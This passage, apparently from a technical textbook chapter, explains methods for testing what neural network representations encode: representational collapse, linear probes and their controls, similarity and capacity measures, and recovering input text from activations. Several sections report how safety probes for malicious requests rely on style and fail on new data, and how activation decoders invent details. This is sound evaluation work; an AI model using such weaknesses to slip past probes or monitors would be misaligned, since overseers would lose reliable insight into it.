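For language models, researchers can derive difficult pairs mathematically, without any search. Barbero and colleagues constructed pairs of texts whose representations converge, where the second text is the first with one more copy of its last token. They call this convergence *representational collapse*, and their proof assumes that information about position fades with distance.

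A one-number example shows why the states converge. Suppose the last token has the value 1, all earlier tokens have the value 0, and attention averages all $n$ tokens equally. A residual connection then adds the last token's own value:

$$1 + \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{for the original}, \qquad 1 + \frac{2}{n+1} \quad \text{with the last token repeated}$$

The results are 1.100 and 1.182 for $n = 10$, and about 1.001 and 1.002 for $n = 1{,}000$. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so both results for $n = 1{,}000$ round to 1 and the texts collide. The proof requires the repeated token because the residual connection also carries the last token's own vector forward, so the states might stay apart if the last tokens differed.

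Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open language model. When the prompt ended in a string of about 50 ones, adding another changed the final state by close to the smallest amount the number format could register. With random digits, the difference also shrank as the string grew, but more slowly. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

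They also reported related errors in Gemini 1.5 (2024). When they asked it for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the sequence reached around 300 digits. It found a zero at the start more easily. When it was asked to count, its errors grew quickly with length, and it often answered 100 whatever the true count.

The collapse theorem doesn't directly cover the missed zero, because changing that digit doesn't add a repeated token. Barbero and colleagues explain the error by counting the routes from each token to the final state. In a five-token text with three layers of attention, the first token has 15 routes and the last has one. They call the resulting loss of sensitivity *over-squashing*. But their formula treats the attention weights as fixed and gives only an upper limit on a token's influence, so it can't show how much influence a particular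 token actually has.

Later work suggests that many counting errors have a cause other than collapse. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) trained linear readers to recover the number of repeated tokens from a small Llama model. The readers explained over 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer on, even though the model's answers were wrong. Collapse therefore can't explain those errors, though it may still matter for longer texts or lower precision.

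A model can also fail to copy a string because it loses track of its position in the string. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading language models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones, where the nearby characters no longer show which occurrence comes next. This failure need not involve a collision in the last-token state, since the model can attend to earlier positions while copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy long binary strings exactly, so the architecture permits the skill, although training may not produce it.

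### Why random prompts gave a different result

von Strauss found that the margin, corrected for vector length, stayed fairly stable as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. This is compatible with the collapse theorem because the pairs were different. The prompts came from film reviews and web pages, and because von Strauss cut them to equal length, a text and its one-token extension could never appear together.

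Simple averaging keeps two texts on different subjects apart however long they get, but one extra token changes the average of $n$ tokens by only about $1/n$. A tester who needs to know whether a network will detect one more entry in a long log should therefore test that change directly, including in logs with many identical entries.

### How the search can mislead

A search may find no matching pair because the method is too weak. Feather and colleagues had this problem with ReLU layers, which turn negative numbers into zero. When they started from noise, many of the layer's outputs were zero. The gradient is also zero there, so the search had no direction to follow. They had to change how they calculated the gradient at the layer they were matching. Restricting the search can also make it fail. When they strongly favoured smooth images, only 2 of 400 searches at one early layer met their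 criteria.

A tester can check how well a search works by running it on a system known to treat certain inputs as the same. For example, they can make a copy of the medication-log assistant that replaces every surname with the same token before the text reaches the network. The search should then find pairs that differ only in the surname. If it misses them, its failure to find pairs in the real system is weak evidence that none exist. The tester should also run the search from several starting points and report the smallest distance it found between two inputs' representations.

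A search may find a pair in which one input is something no user would ever send. With text, gradient descent can also produce vectors that don't correspond to any token. To avoid both problems, a search for the medication-log assistant could start with a valid log and allow only realistic edits to names, doses, units and times. With 500 editable places and 20 alternatives for each, there are 10,000 single edits. Testing them all, keeping the ten closest matches and repeating this for four more rounds takes about 410,000 runs of the model. At every step, the search should keep only logs that require a different answer from the original, because differences that don't change the answer may be safe to ignore.

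Even a realistic pair shows only that the network can confuse two inputs, not how often it will. Unless an attacker can choose the input, the tester should look for a feature the two inputs share, such as a long run of identical entries, and estimate how often it appears in real logs.

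## Testing whether a simple reader can tell the inputs apart

Even when two inputs have different representations, a simple calculation may not be able to tell them apart, as with the two-number code described at the start. A *linear probe* tests whether weighted sums of the numbers in a representation can recover a property, such as the dose a patient is due. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method by training linear classifiers on the activations of two image networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

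### Fitting a linear probe

Take the assistant that answers questions about a medication log with eight possible doses. The probe turns a representation $x$ into a probability for each dose:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one dose, so with 4,096 numbers in $x$ the probe has 32,776 numbers to learn. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure has five steps:

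1. **Divide the names and templates first.** For example, put 300 names and 36 templates in a training group, 100 names and 12 templates in a validation group, and the same in a test group. Then write the logs within each group. If the tester writes the logs first and splits them at random, most test names and templates will also appear in training.
2. **Balance the labels.** Each dose should be equally common for every name, position in the log and log length.
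3. **Collect the activations.** Run the model on each log and question, and save the last-token state at every layer. Rescale the numbers using averages from the training logs only.
4. **Fit one probe per layer.** Use the training logs to fit the weights and the validation logs to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights.
5. **Score the test logs once.** Report accuracy for every layer next to the floor, and mark the layer chosen in step 4.

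Ravulapalli and colleagues split 600 trials into thirds in this way and repeated the process three times per model. The chosen layer changed between repeats for 10 of their 16 models, so chance affects the choice.

### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples says almost nothing about the representation. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a plane through the origin in $N$ dimensions can split $P$ points into two groups in this many ways:

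$$C(P, N) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{P-1}{k}$$

The points must be in *general position*, which rules out special alignments such as three points on a line in two dimensions. If $P$ is no larger than $N$, the formula gives $2^P$, the total number of possible labellings. At $P = 2N$, it gives exactly half of $2^P$.

A movable threshold works like one extra dimension, so a straight line on a flat sheet can produce all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are the ones the two-number code needs.

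In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 4,096 points and half of all labellings of 8,192. A probe trained on 2,000 logs can therefore reach 100% on those logs even if the tester randomly shuffles the doses. A probe trained on shuffled doses would score about 12.5% on new logs, the rate for guessing among eight doses.

### Control tasks

A probe can also label new examples accurately by memorising, if those examples contain words from its training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. Their *control task* gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

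The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

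For the medication log, a control task could assign each patient a fixed random dose and train the probe to predict it. The test has to use new logs about the same patients the probe was trained on. With new patients, the probe would score at chance no matter how much it could memorise. For the same reason, a strict split by patient name already removes most of the problem of memorisation.

Selectivity has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. When selectivity is low, the tester can't tell whether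 the probe used the property or something else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, so the result doesn't show that the property is missing.

### Description length

Another approach measures how much work the probe needs to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the *online* version, she sends the first block without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send if the probe gave it probability $p$.

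Suppose there are 800 logs with eight equally common doses, so that each label costs 3 bits without a probe. The illustrative figures below compare a representation that follows a clear rule with one that needs many examples:

| Block | Clear rule, bits per label | Weak rule, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 logs | 3 | 3 |
| Next 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Next 200 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Last 400 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
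| **Total for all 800** | **540 bits** | **1,200 bits** |

Both totals are below the 2,400 bits needed without a probe, and both probes might reach high accuracy. But the second representation's total is more than twice the first's because its rule is harder to learn.

On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real word labels and 91.9% on random ones. The difference was much clearer in the length of the online code, which was 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 for the random ones. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The real labels still had the shorter code, at 173,000 bits against 302,000.

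Description length doesn't show which rule the probe learned. If every 50 mg entry in the training logs ends in a full stop and no other entry does, the probe can learn that shortcut from a few examples and get a very short description length.

### What happens when the inputs change

Testing a probe on inputs from a different source can expose its reliance on shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes to recognise malicious requests to language models. The probes scored above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% on malicious requests from two other collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets, so high scores there didn't require understanding harm.

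The researchers then rewrote malicious requests to be harmless while keeping their structure, as in "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them as malicious. Most of these errors disappeared when the rewrite also changed the phrasing. The errors arose partly because each probe was trained on one harmless dataset and one malicious one, so it could use any difference in style to tell them apart. The result shows that these probes relied on style, but the models may still represent harm.

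*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes that predict language learners' proficiency. Their performance fell by 37.9% on unfamiliar collections of writing, apparently because they relied on language and topic.

A probe can fail on new inputs because the activations lack the information or because they encode it differently, and retraining the probe on those inputs helps distinguish the two. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was reliable. Their score is 1 for the best possible ranking of answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe of the middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 on a dataset left out of a varied training mix, and 0.26 to 0.35 after larger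 changes. The probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. Linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same new dataset, so the information was there but its relation to the activations had changed.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that retraining the probe doesn't always help. They added typos to true and false statements, changed the word order or translated them, then trained new probes on the altered versions. The probes still got worse as the text became less like the model's training data, even for questions the model answered correctly. Some of the loss may come from the alterations themselves, since a bad machine translation can change whether a statement is true. Even so, the result suggests that unusual wording can make the property itself harder to read, in a way that better training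 data for the probe wouldn't fix.

The direction that represents a property can also reverse. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. When the conversation began with an instruction to give opposite answers, the probe's scores flipped. Training the probe on such conversations as well kept it accurate on general science questions, but its scores still flipped on questions about consciousness during a long role-play about whether the model was conscious. A score of 10% on a yes-or-no probe therefore suggests that the direction has reversed, rather than that the information is missing.

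Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. One cause is that averaging a probe's score over all positions dilutes the signal in long prompts. Twenty suspicious tokens that each score 1 raise the average by 0.1 in a 200-token prompt but by only 0.001 in a 20,000-token prompt. Using the highest score instead of the average helped.

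Some probes transfer without retraining. Ravulapalli and colleagues used a probe's disagreement with the model's answer to detect errors, and this worked better than using the model's own confidence. Without retraining, the probe kept this advantage in all six models when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of interference, one at a time. It kept the advantage in five of the six when they combined two changes.

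### Comparing patterns of similarity

*Representational similarity analysis*, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008 to compare brain recordings with models, doesn't require the labelled examples or training procedure that probes do. The tester calculates the distance between every pair of representations, lists the distances the pairs ought to have, and correlates the two lists. The second list can instead come from another layer or network, even one with a different number of dimensions.

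The method gives most weight to whatever differences are largest. In the earlier code for dose and wording, for example, the four possible sentences have these vectors:

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| 5 mg, first wording | (0, 0) |
| 5 mg, second wording | (0, 3) |
| 50 mg, first wording | (1, 0) |
| 50 mg, second wording | (1, 3) |

The six distances have a rank correlation of exactly zero with a list that has 0 for pairs with the same dose and 1 for pairs with different doses. A similar list based on wording gives 0.87. You can still read the dose from the first number, so a low correlation shows only that a property doesn't dominate the layout.

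### Pattern-separation curves

Neuroscientists measure pattern separation by creating inputs of known similarity, recording a circuit's responses, and comparing the similarity among the responses with the similarity among the inputs, as *Temporal pattern separation in hippocampal neurons through multiplexed neural codes* describes. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* applies this method to a simulated circuit. It replaces one set of 700 input signals with another in steps of 10%, which gives eleven inputs ranging from entirely the first set to entirely the second.

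A tester can gradually turn one medication log into another by replacing its entries with the other's a few at a time. Plotting output similarity against input similarity then shows whether a stage separates similar inputs. Points below the diagonal indicate separation, provided both axes use the same measure.

Vectors can be separable but have cosines close to 1 if they all share a large offset. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every number gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 0.995, but the distance between them is unchanged and a linear reader can still separate them. Subtracting the average representation before calculating cosines removes the shared offset.

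Single-number indices can be even more misleading. Kim and Lim (2023), in *Effect of Adult-Born Immature Granule Cells on Pattern Separation*, use one that divides the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs:

$$S_d = \frac{D^{\text{out}}}{D^{\text{in}}}, \qquad D = \frac{(1 - \rho)/2}{\text{fraction of cells active}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two patterns, and a value of $S_d$ above 1 counts as separation. In their simulated dentate gyrus, 10% of input cells and 6% of output cells were active. The table works out the index for two levels of overlap between the inputs:

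| Overlap | $(1-\rho)/2$, inputs | $(1-\rho)/2$, outputs | $S_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.222 | 0.323 | 2.42 |
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.351 | 1.17 |

In the second row, the outputs are more alike than the inputs, but the index still indicates separation. Dividing by the fraction of active cells multiplies every result by 10/6, so sparse activity alone can push the index above 1.

Bird, Cuntz and Jedlicka (2024), in *Robust and consistent measures of pattern separation based on information theory*, show how far this can go. They deleted spikes (a neuron's electrical pulses) at random from simulated recordings. The five standard measures they tested rose as they deleted more, and peaked when the recordings were almost empty. Meanwhile, the information the outputs carried about the inputs fell. One of their replacements multiplies the share of spikes removed by that information:

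$$\Upsilon_M = \frac{m_X - n_Y}{m_X}\, I_{X,Y}$$

The input has $m_X$ spikes, the output has $n_Y$, and $I_{X,Y}$ is their mutual information. The result is zero if the circuit removes no spikes or destroys all the information.

In the two-neuron simulation described earlier, Wang and colleagues also found that correlation, cosine and three other common measures did not detect changes in how often the neurons fired together if each neuron's firing rate stayed the same. For example, each neuron might fire in half of all time bins in both patterns. In one pattern they fire independently, and in the other they fire together in 40% of bins and are both silent in another 40%. Mutual information did detect such changes, but it didn't rise steadily as the patterns became more different. A linear reader of single time bins can't detect them either, as with the two-number code.

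Wang and colleagues propose treating each input as producing a probability distribution over outputs, and measuring how quickly that distribution changes as the input changes:

$$ds^2 = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\, d\xi_i\, d\xi_j$$

The $\xi_i$ describe the input, and the *Fisher information* $g_{ij}$ measures how much information an output carries about small changes in them. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of neurons grows. It is much simpler when the representations vary only by random noise of the same size $\sigma$ in every direction, because the measure then reduces to the distance between two representations divided by $\sigma$. This is similar to the earlier comparison between the margin and the system's errors.

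### Manifold capacity

*Manifold capacity* measures how many categories a linear reader could sort into two arbitrary groups. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky set out the general theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2018). The representations of all the inputs in one category, such as every sentence that prescribes 5 mg, form a cloud, called a manifold. Suppose each of $P$ clouds in $N$ dimensions gets a plus or minus sign at random. In high dimensions, as $P$ increases, the probability that one plane can separate all the plus clouds from all the minus clouds drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The capacity $\alpha$ is the value of $P/N$ at which this drop occurs.

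If each cloud is a single point, Cover's result gives a capacity of 2. At the other extreme, suppose each cloud extends without limit in $D$ directions. The plane must run parallel to all of these directions or it will cut through a cloud. With $P$ clouds, that uses up $PD$ dimensions. In the remaining $N - PD$, each cloud looks like a point, so Cover's result applies again:

$$P = 2(N - PD) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{1 + 2D}$$

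Most real clouds are between these extremes. Let $R$ be a cloud's radius divided by the distance from its centre to the origin. When $D$ is large and $R\sqrt{D}$ is well above 1, the capacity is roughly

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}$$

A 4,096-dimensional representation can hold about 80 such clouds when their radius $R$ is 1 and their dimension $D$ is 100. Halving $D$ raises this to about 160, and halving $R$ instead raises it to about 200. In the theory, $R$ and $D$ depend on the points that constrain the separating plane, so a few unusual sentences can affect them more than hundreds of typical ones.

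A tester can also measure capacity directly by projecting the clouds onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until half of the random sign patterns become impossible to separate. If this happens at 300 dimensions with 60 categories, the capacity is 60/300, or 0.2.

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Uri Cohen and colleagues found that capacity rises through the layers of trained image classifiers as the clouds become smaller and lower-dimensional. The original theory assumes the clouds point in random directions. In 2023, Albert Wakhloo, Tamara Sussman and Chung extended it to clouds with correlated positions and shapes, a more realistic assumption for similar doses or names. But the theoretical estimate still averages over categories, so one overlapping pair among many may barely affect it. Important pairs, such as 5 mg and 50 mg, need separate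 checks.

### Choosing a method

For the medication log, a linear probe on new names and templates is the best main test because it gives an error rate for a distinction that matters. The other methods help explain its result or compare layers:

| Method | What it assumes | What a pass shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | Correct labels and a test set free of training names and templates | A linear reader can recover the property from similar new inputs | Nonlinear codes, and shortcuts that also work in the test set |
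| **Control task** | Random labels are a fair test of memorising | Memorising individual items is unlikely to explain the score | Shortcuts that apply to many items |
| **Description length** | A fixed training method and order of examples | The probe needs little data to learn a rule | Whether the rule is the intended one |
| **Similarity analysis** | A suitable distance measure and reference list | The overall layout matches the reference | Readable properties that cause only small differences |
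| **Separation curve** | Comparable measures for inputs and outputs | Similar inputs move apart | Lost information, and codes that depend on combinations of activations |
| **Manifold capacity** | Many examples of each category | A linear reader can separate many arbitrary groupings | Individual pairs that overlap, and nonlinear codes |

### Readable but unused

None of these methods shows that the model uses the information the reader finds. Voita and Titov note that ordinary probes aren't much more accurate on trained networks than on randomly initialised ones. An untrained network can't do the task, so a probe that succeeds on one must be reading information passed through from the input.

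Trained models also vary in how much a readable property affects their answers. In eight models, Ravulapalli and colleagues used a probe to choose a layer, then shifted the internal state at that layer towards its average for the correct answer. The shift corrected every wrong answer in some models but only 18% of them in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

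## Recovering the input from the representation

A probe recovers one property the tester has chosen, such as a dose. Inversion methods are designed to recover the whole input from a network's activations. If they return the exact text, the activations must contain enough information to identify it.

### Exact recovery by search

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem that different prompts almost always get different states into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the model itself and the observed states at every position of one layer. In a left-to-right model, each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SipIt can recover the tokens one at a time. For "Ann loves pie", it works like this:

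1. Run the model on candidate first tokens until one gives a state that matches the first observed state. That token is "Ann".
2. Keep "Ann" and try candidates after it until one matches the second observed state. That token is "loves".
3. Keep "Ann loves" and continue in the same way to the end of the text.

In the worst case, SipIt tries the whole vocabulary at every position. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, that is 20 × 50,257, or about one million trials. Trying every possible 20-token prompt would take about $10^{94}$ trials.

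A search in random order tests about half the vocabulary at each position. SipIt is faster because it uses gradients to choose candidates. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token, moves that vector to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one, and tests the token nearest to it. If that token fails, SipIt rules it out and continues the search.

On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including those made of random tokens. It took about 28 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3,890 seconds for the random-order search. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method for finding approximate prompts, took even longer and recovered none.

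SipIt still finds the right token when the observed state is noisy, as long as the error is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens produce after the same prefix.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. SipIt recovered every token after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. This result supports the claim about noise only if the search used a different version of the model from the one that produced the states, because with the same rounded weights the correct token would match exactly.

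Having the states at every position makes recovering the input much easier. Each token's own vector feeds directly into the state at its position, so SipIt never has to recover a token from a later state. It would work even on a network with attention switched off, where the state at "pie" contains nothing about Ann. Its success therefore doesn't show that any state links Ann to pie.

The last-token state alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of recovering the prompt from it efficiently to future work. Recovery is difficult because a search can compare this state only with complete prompts, so it can't confirm the first word before searching for the second.

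If there are few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all to find the one that produced a given state. Each test log for the medication assistant has eight patients with eight different doses, so there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the doses. Without noise, the right log always reproduces its own state, so the search succeeds whenever no two logs produce the same state. To learn more than whether logs share a state, the tester has to add the errors that the deployed system makes.

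### When a gradient search fails

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a search that checks real tokens less often. It also uses the states at every position. At each one, it adjusts a vector for up to a set number of steps, then tests the nearest tokens and keeps the first that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it keeps the nearest token anyway. The table shows the results for 10-token prompts on GPT-2 Small:

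| Maximum steps | Maximum tokens tested | Source of prompts | Prompts recovered exactly | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10% | 11.1 s |
| 600 | 100 | Web pages | 35% | 9.7 s |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 66.9% | 15.4 s |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 97.5% | 27.5 s |

Testing more tokens and doubling the number of steps probably both contributed to the improvement in the last row, since a separate run with 2,000 steps and 2,000 tokens recovered about 84% of prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to testing more tokens. The best setting is also closer to brute force, since 10,000 tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, this setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token, while SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token.

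Most errors involved common words. With 1,000 steps, 417 of the 542 wrong tokens started with a space, and "the", "and" and "of" were among the most frequent failures. These words have similar vectors, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms have more distinctive vectors and were easier to recover, so the most sensitive details in a medication log may be the easiest for an attacker to recover.

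The search caused these failures. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the model on the recovered text, a correct text reproduced the observed states almost perfectly, while a wrong token raised the accumulated error by about ten orders of magnitude. The states therefore contained enough information to distinguish the right text from a wrong one, even when the search failed. An attacker or auditor can use the same check to tell whether a recovery worked without seeing the original text.

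Some systems run a model's early layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server. This doesn't keep the text private from anyone who has both the model and the activations, so developers should protect stored or transmitted activations as carefully as the text.

### Trained inverters

A trained inverter learns from many examples to turn vectors into text, so it can work from the last-token state alone. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that passes this state to a second language model, which writes out the text. This method recovered roughly half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, a word-overlap score (1 means the same words) fell from 0.62 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones.

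The output usually kept the topic but often changed the details. For example, a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became one about 14 films submitted to the 80th. The same kind of error in a medication log would still show that a patient takes a drug but give the wrong dose.

The inverter could also get some words right just by knowing how Wikipedia articles usually read. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues trained it on states paired with unrelated passages. Its score for matching tokens fell from 0.48 to 0.09, so most of the recovered words depended on the state. Its score for similar meaning fell only from 0.78 to 0.40, so the appropriate baseline for that score is about 0.40 rather than zero.

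Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found that recovery declined more steeply with text length. From the last-token state of a small Llama model, trained decoders recovered about 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5% in 512-token texts. In a smaller transformer that Badger trained from scratch, recovery at 512 tokens was 4.7% before any training and 5.0% after training on next-token prediction.

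Badger concludes that these states contain little information about the input. The injectivity theorem supports the narrower conclusion that a decoder couldn't extract the information within the training budget of about 24 hours on one H100 chip. Badger also tested the method on a network built to store its whole input. That network's original decoder recovered 92% of tokens, and a newly trained one recovered 77%. The method can therefore find text that a network stores in a decodable form, but it underestimates how much is stored.

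Other inverters use only a model's output. An early one, by John Morris and colleagues, recovered 27% of prompts exactly from next-token probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that, in exact arithmetic, these probabilities almost always identify the prompt.

Later methods recovered more from the same kind of data. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, 2025) used the probabilities from several steps of the response. The share of prompts it recovered exactly was 2 to 3.5 times that of the best earlier methods, and in one case rose from 17% to 60%. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained inverter with a search, which recovered natural texts of up to 17 tokens from the model's output scores with no false positives.

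In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter using text that the target model had generated, without access to the model's internals. Many prompts can lead to similar responses, so their method can return several candidate prompts. A prompt that reproduces the response isn't necessarily the one the user wrote.

### Turning activations into words

Some methods describe an activation in words or answer questions about it, such as "What dose is Ana due?" An early example is Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It copies an activation from one run into a second run with a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the model completes the sentence. This needs no training if both runs use the same model.

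Later methods train the decoder. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models as decoders that answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the decoder named a secret word that the other model had learned to give clues to without saying it.

A *natural language autoencoder* learns without labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild it from the description. The first model earns a reward when the second rebuilds the activation accurately. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

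The main source of error in all these methods is that the decoder can produce a plausible answer from what it learned in training. A decoder asked for a country's currency needs to read only the country's name from the activation, because it can supply the currency itself, whether or not the model under test had computed it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared decoders with a model given only the original text. Across six kinds of fact, a trained decoder for Llama 3 scored 64% on average, the same as the text-only model. Patchscopes scored 38%, even though any correct answer among its many attempts at a question counted. A model that answered from text reconstructed from the activations also matched the trained decoder on most of the tasks.

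Li and colleagues then trained the target model on facts about invented people, which the decoder couldn't know. When the people's attributes fitted their names, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. With shuffled attributes, it was right 3% of the time, and when the attributes were also invented, never. The decoder had apparently been guessing the country from the names.

The zero score alone doesn't prove that the decoder missed available information. On a larger set of invented people, a linear probe got only 18% to 38% right with at most ten possible answers, so the facts may have been hard to read from the activations. In the more convincing reverse experiment, Li and colleagues gave the decoder facts that the target model had never learned, and the decoder still answered up to 50% of questions "correctly".

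Natural language autoencoders also invent details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four released autoencoders and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of their claims. In an example from another autoencoder in the study, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three other names. Some unsupported claims could still be true, because they may describe the model's internal plans, which wouldn't appear in the text.

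The descriptions still carry information about the text. A separate model given only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An auditor can therefore rely more on their general themes than on a specific name or number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

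More accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more accurate description, because false statements can also help rebuild an activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes autoencoders that started from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. Lek and colleagues note that different starting points led to similar reconstruction accuracy, even though the descriptions differed in plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information, not that it is true.

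Newer versions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) cut the number of false claims but found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

### Controls for activation-to-text decoders

Suppose a tester uses a decoder to recover Ana's paracetamol dose, and the dose is 500 mg in 90% of the logs. A decoder that detects the drug and always outputs "500 mg" will be right 90% of the time without reading the dose.

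One control is to shuffle the activations, so that the decoder gets the question about Ana's log with the activation from another patient's log. If it still scores about 90%, its original score is no better than the floor. For scores based on cosine similarity, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses mismatched activations to set the floor and rescales the result:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\text{cosine} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

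A cosine of 0.9 looks high, but if mismatched pairs average 0.8, the rescaled score is only 0.5.

Unrelated activations can make this control too easy. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the rebuilding half of a released autoencoder to judge which description best matched an activation. The original description matched better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than versions with one claim changed to a false one in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which isn't clearly better than chance. The test assumes that the original description is true, but some of the claims may have been false before they were changed.

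Counterfactual inputs are a harder control. The tester changes Ana's dose from 500 mg to 250 mg, leaves the rest of the log unchanged and checks whether the decoder's answer changes. The decoder that always outputs "500 mg" will get every altered log wrong. To check whether the decoder matches each dose to the right person, the tester can swap Ana's dose with Ben's. Lek and colleagues use a similar comparison, illustrated by "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps the activations while keeping the list of possible answers fixed, so any change in the answers' ranking must come from the activations.

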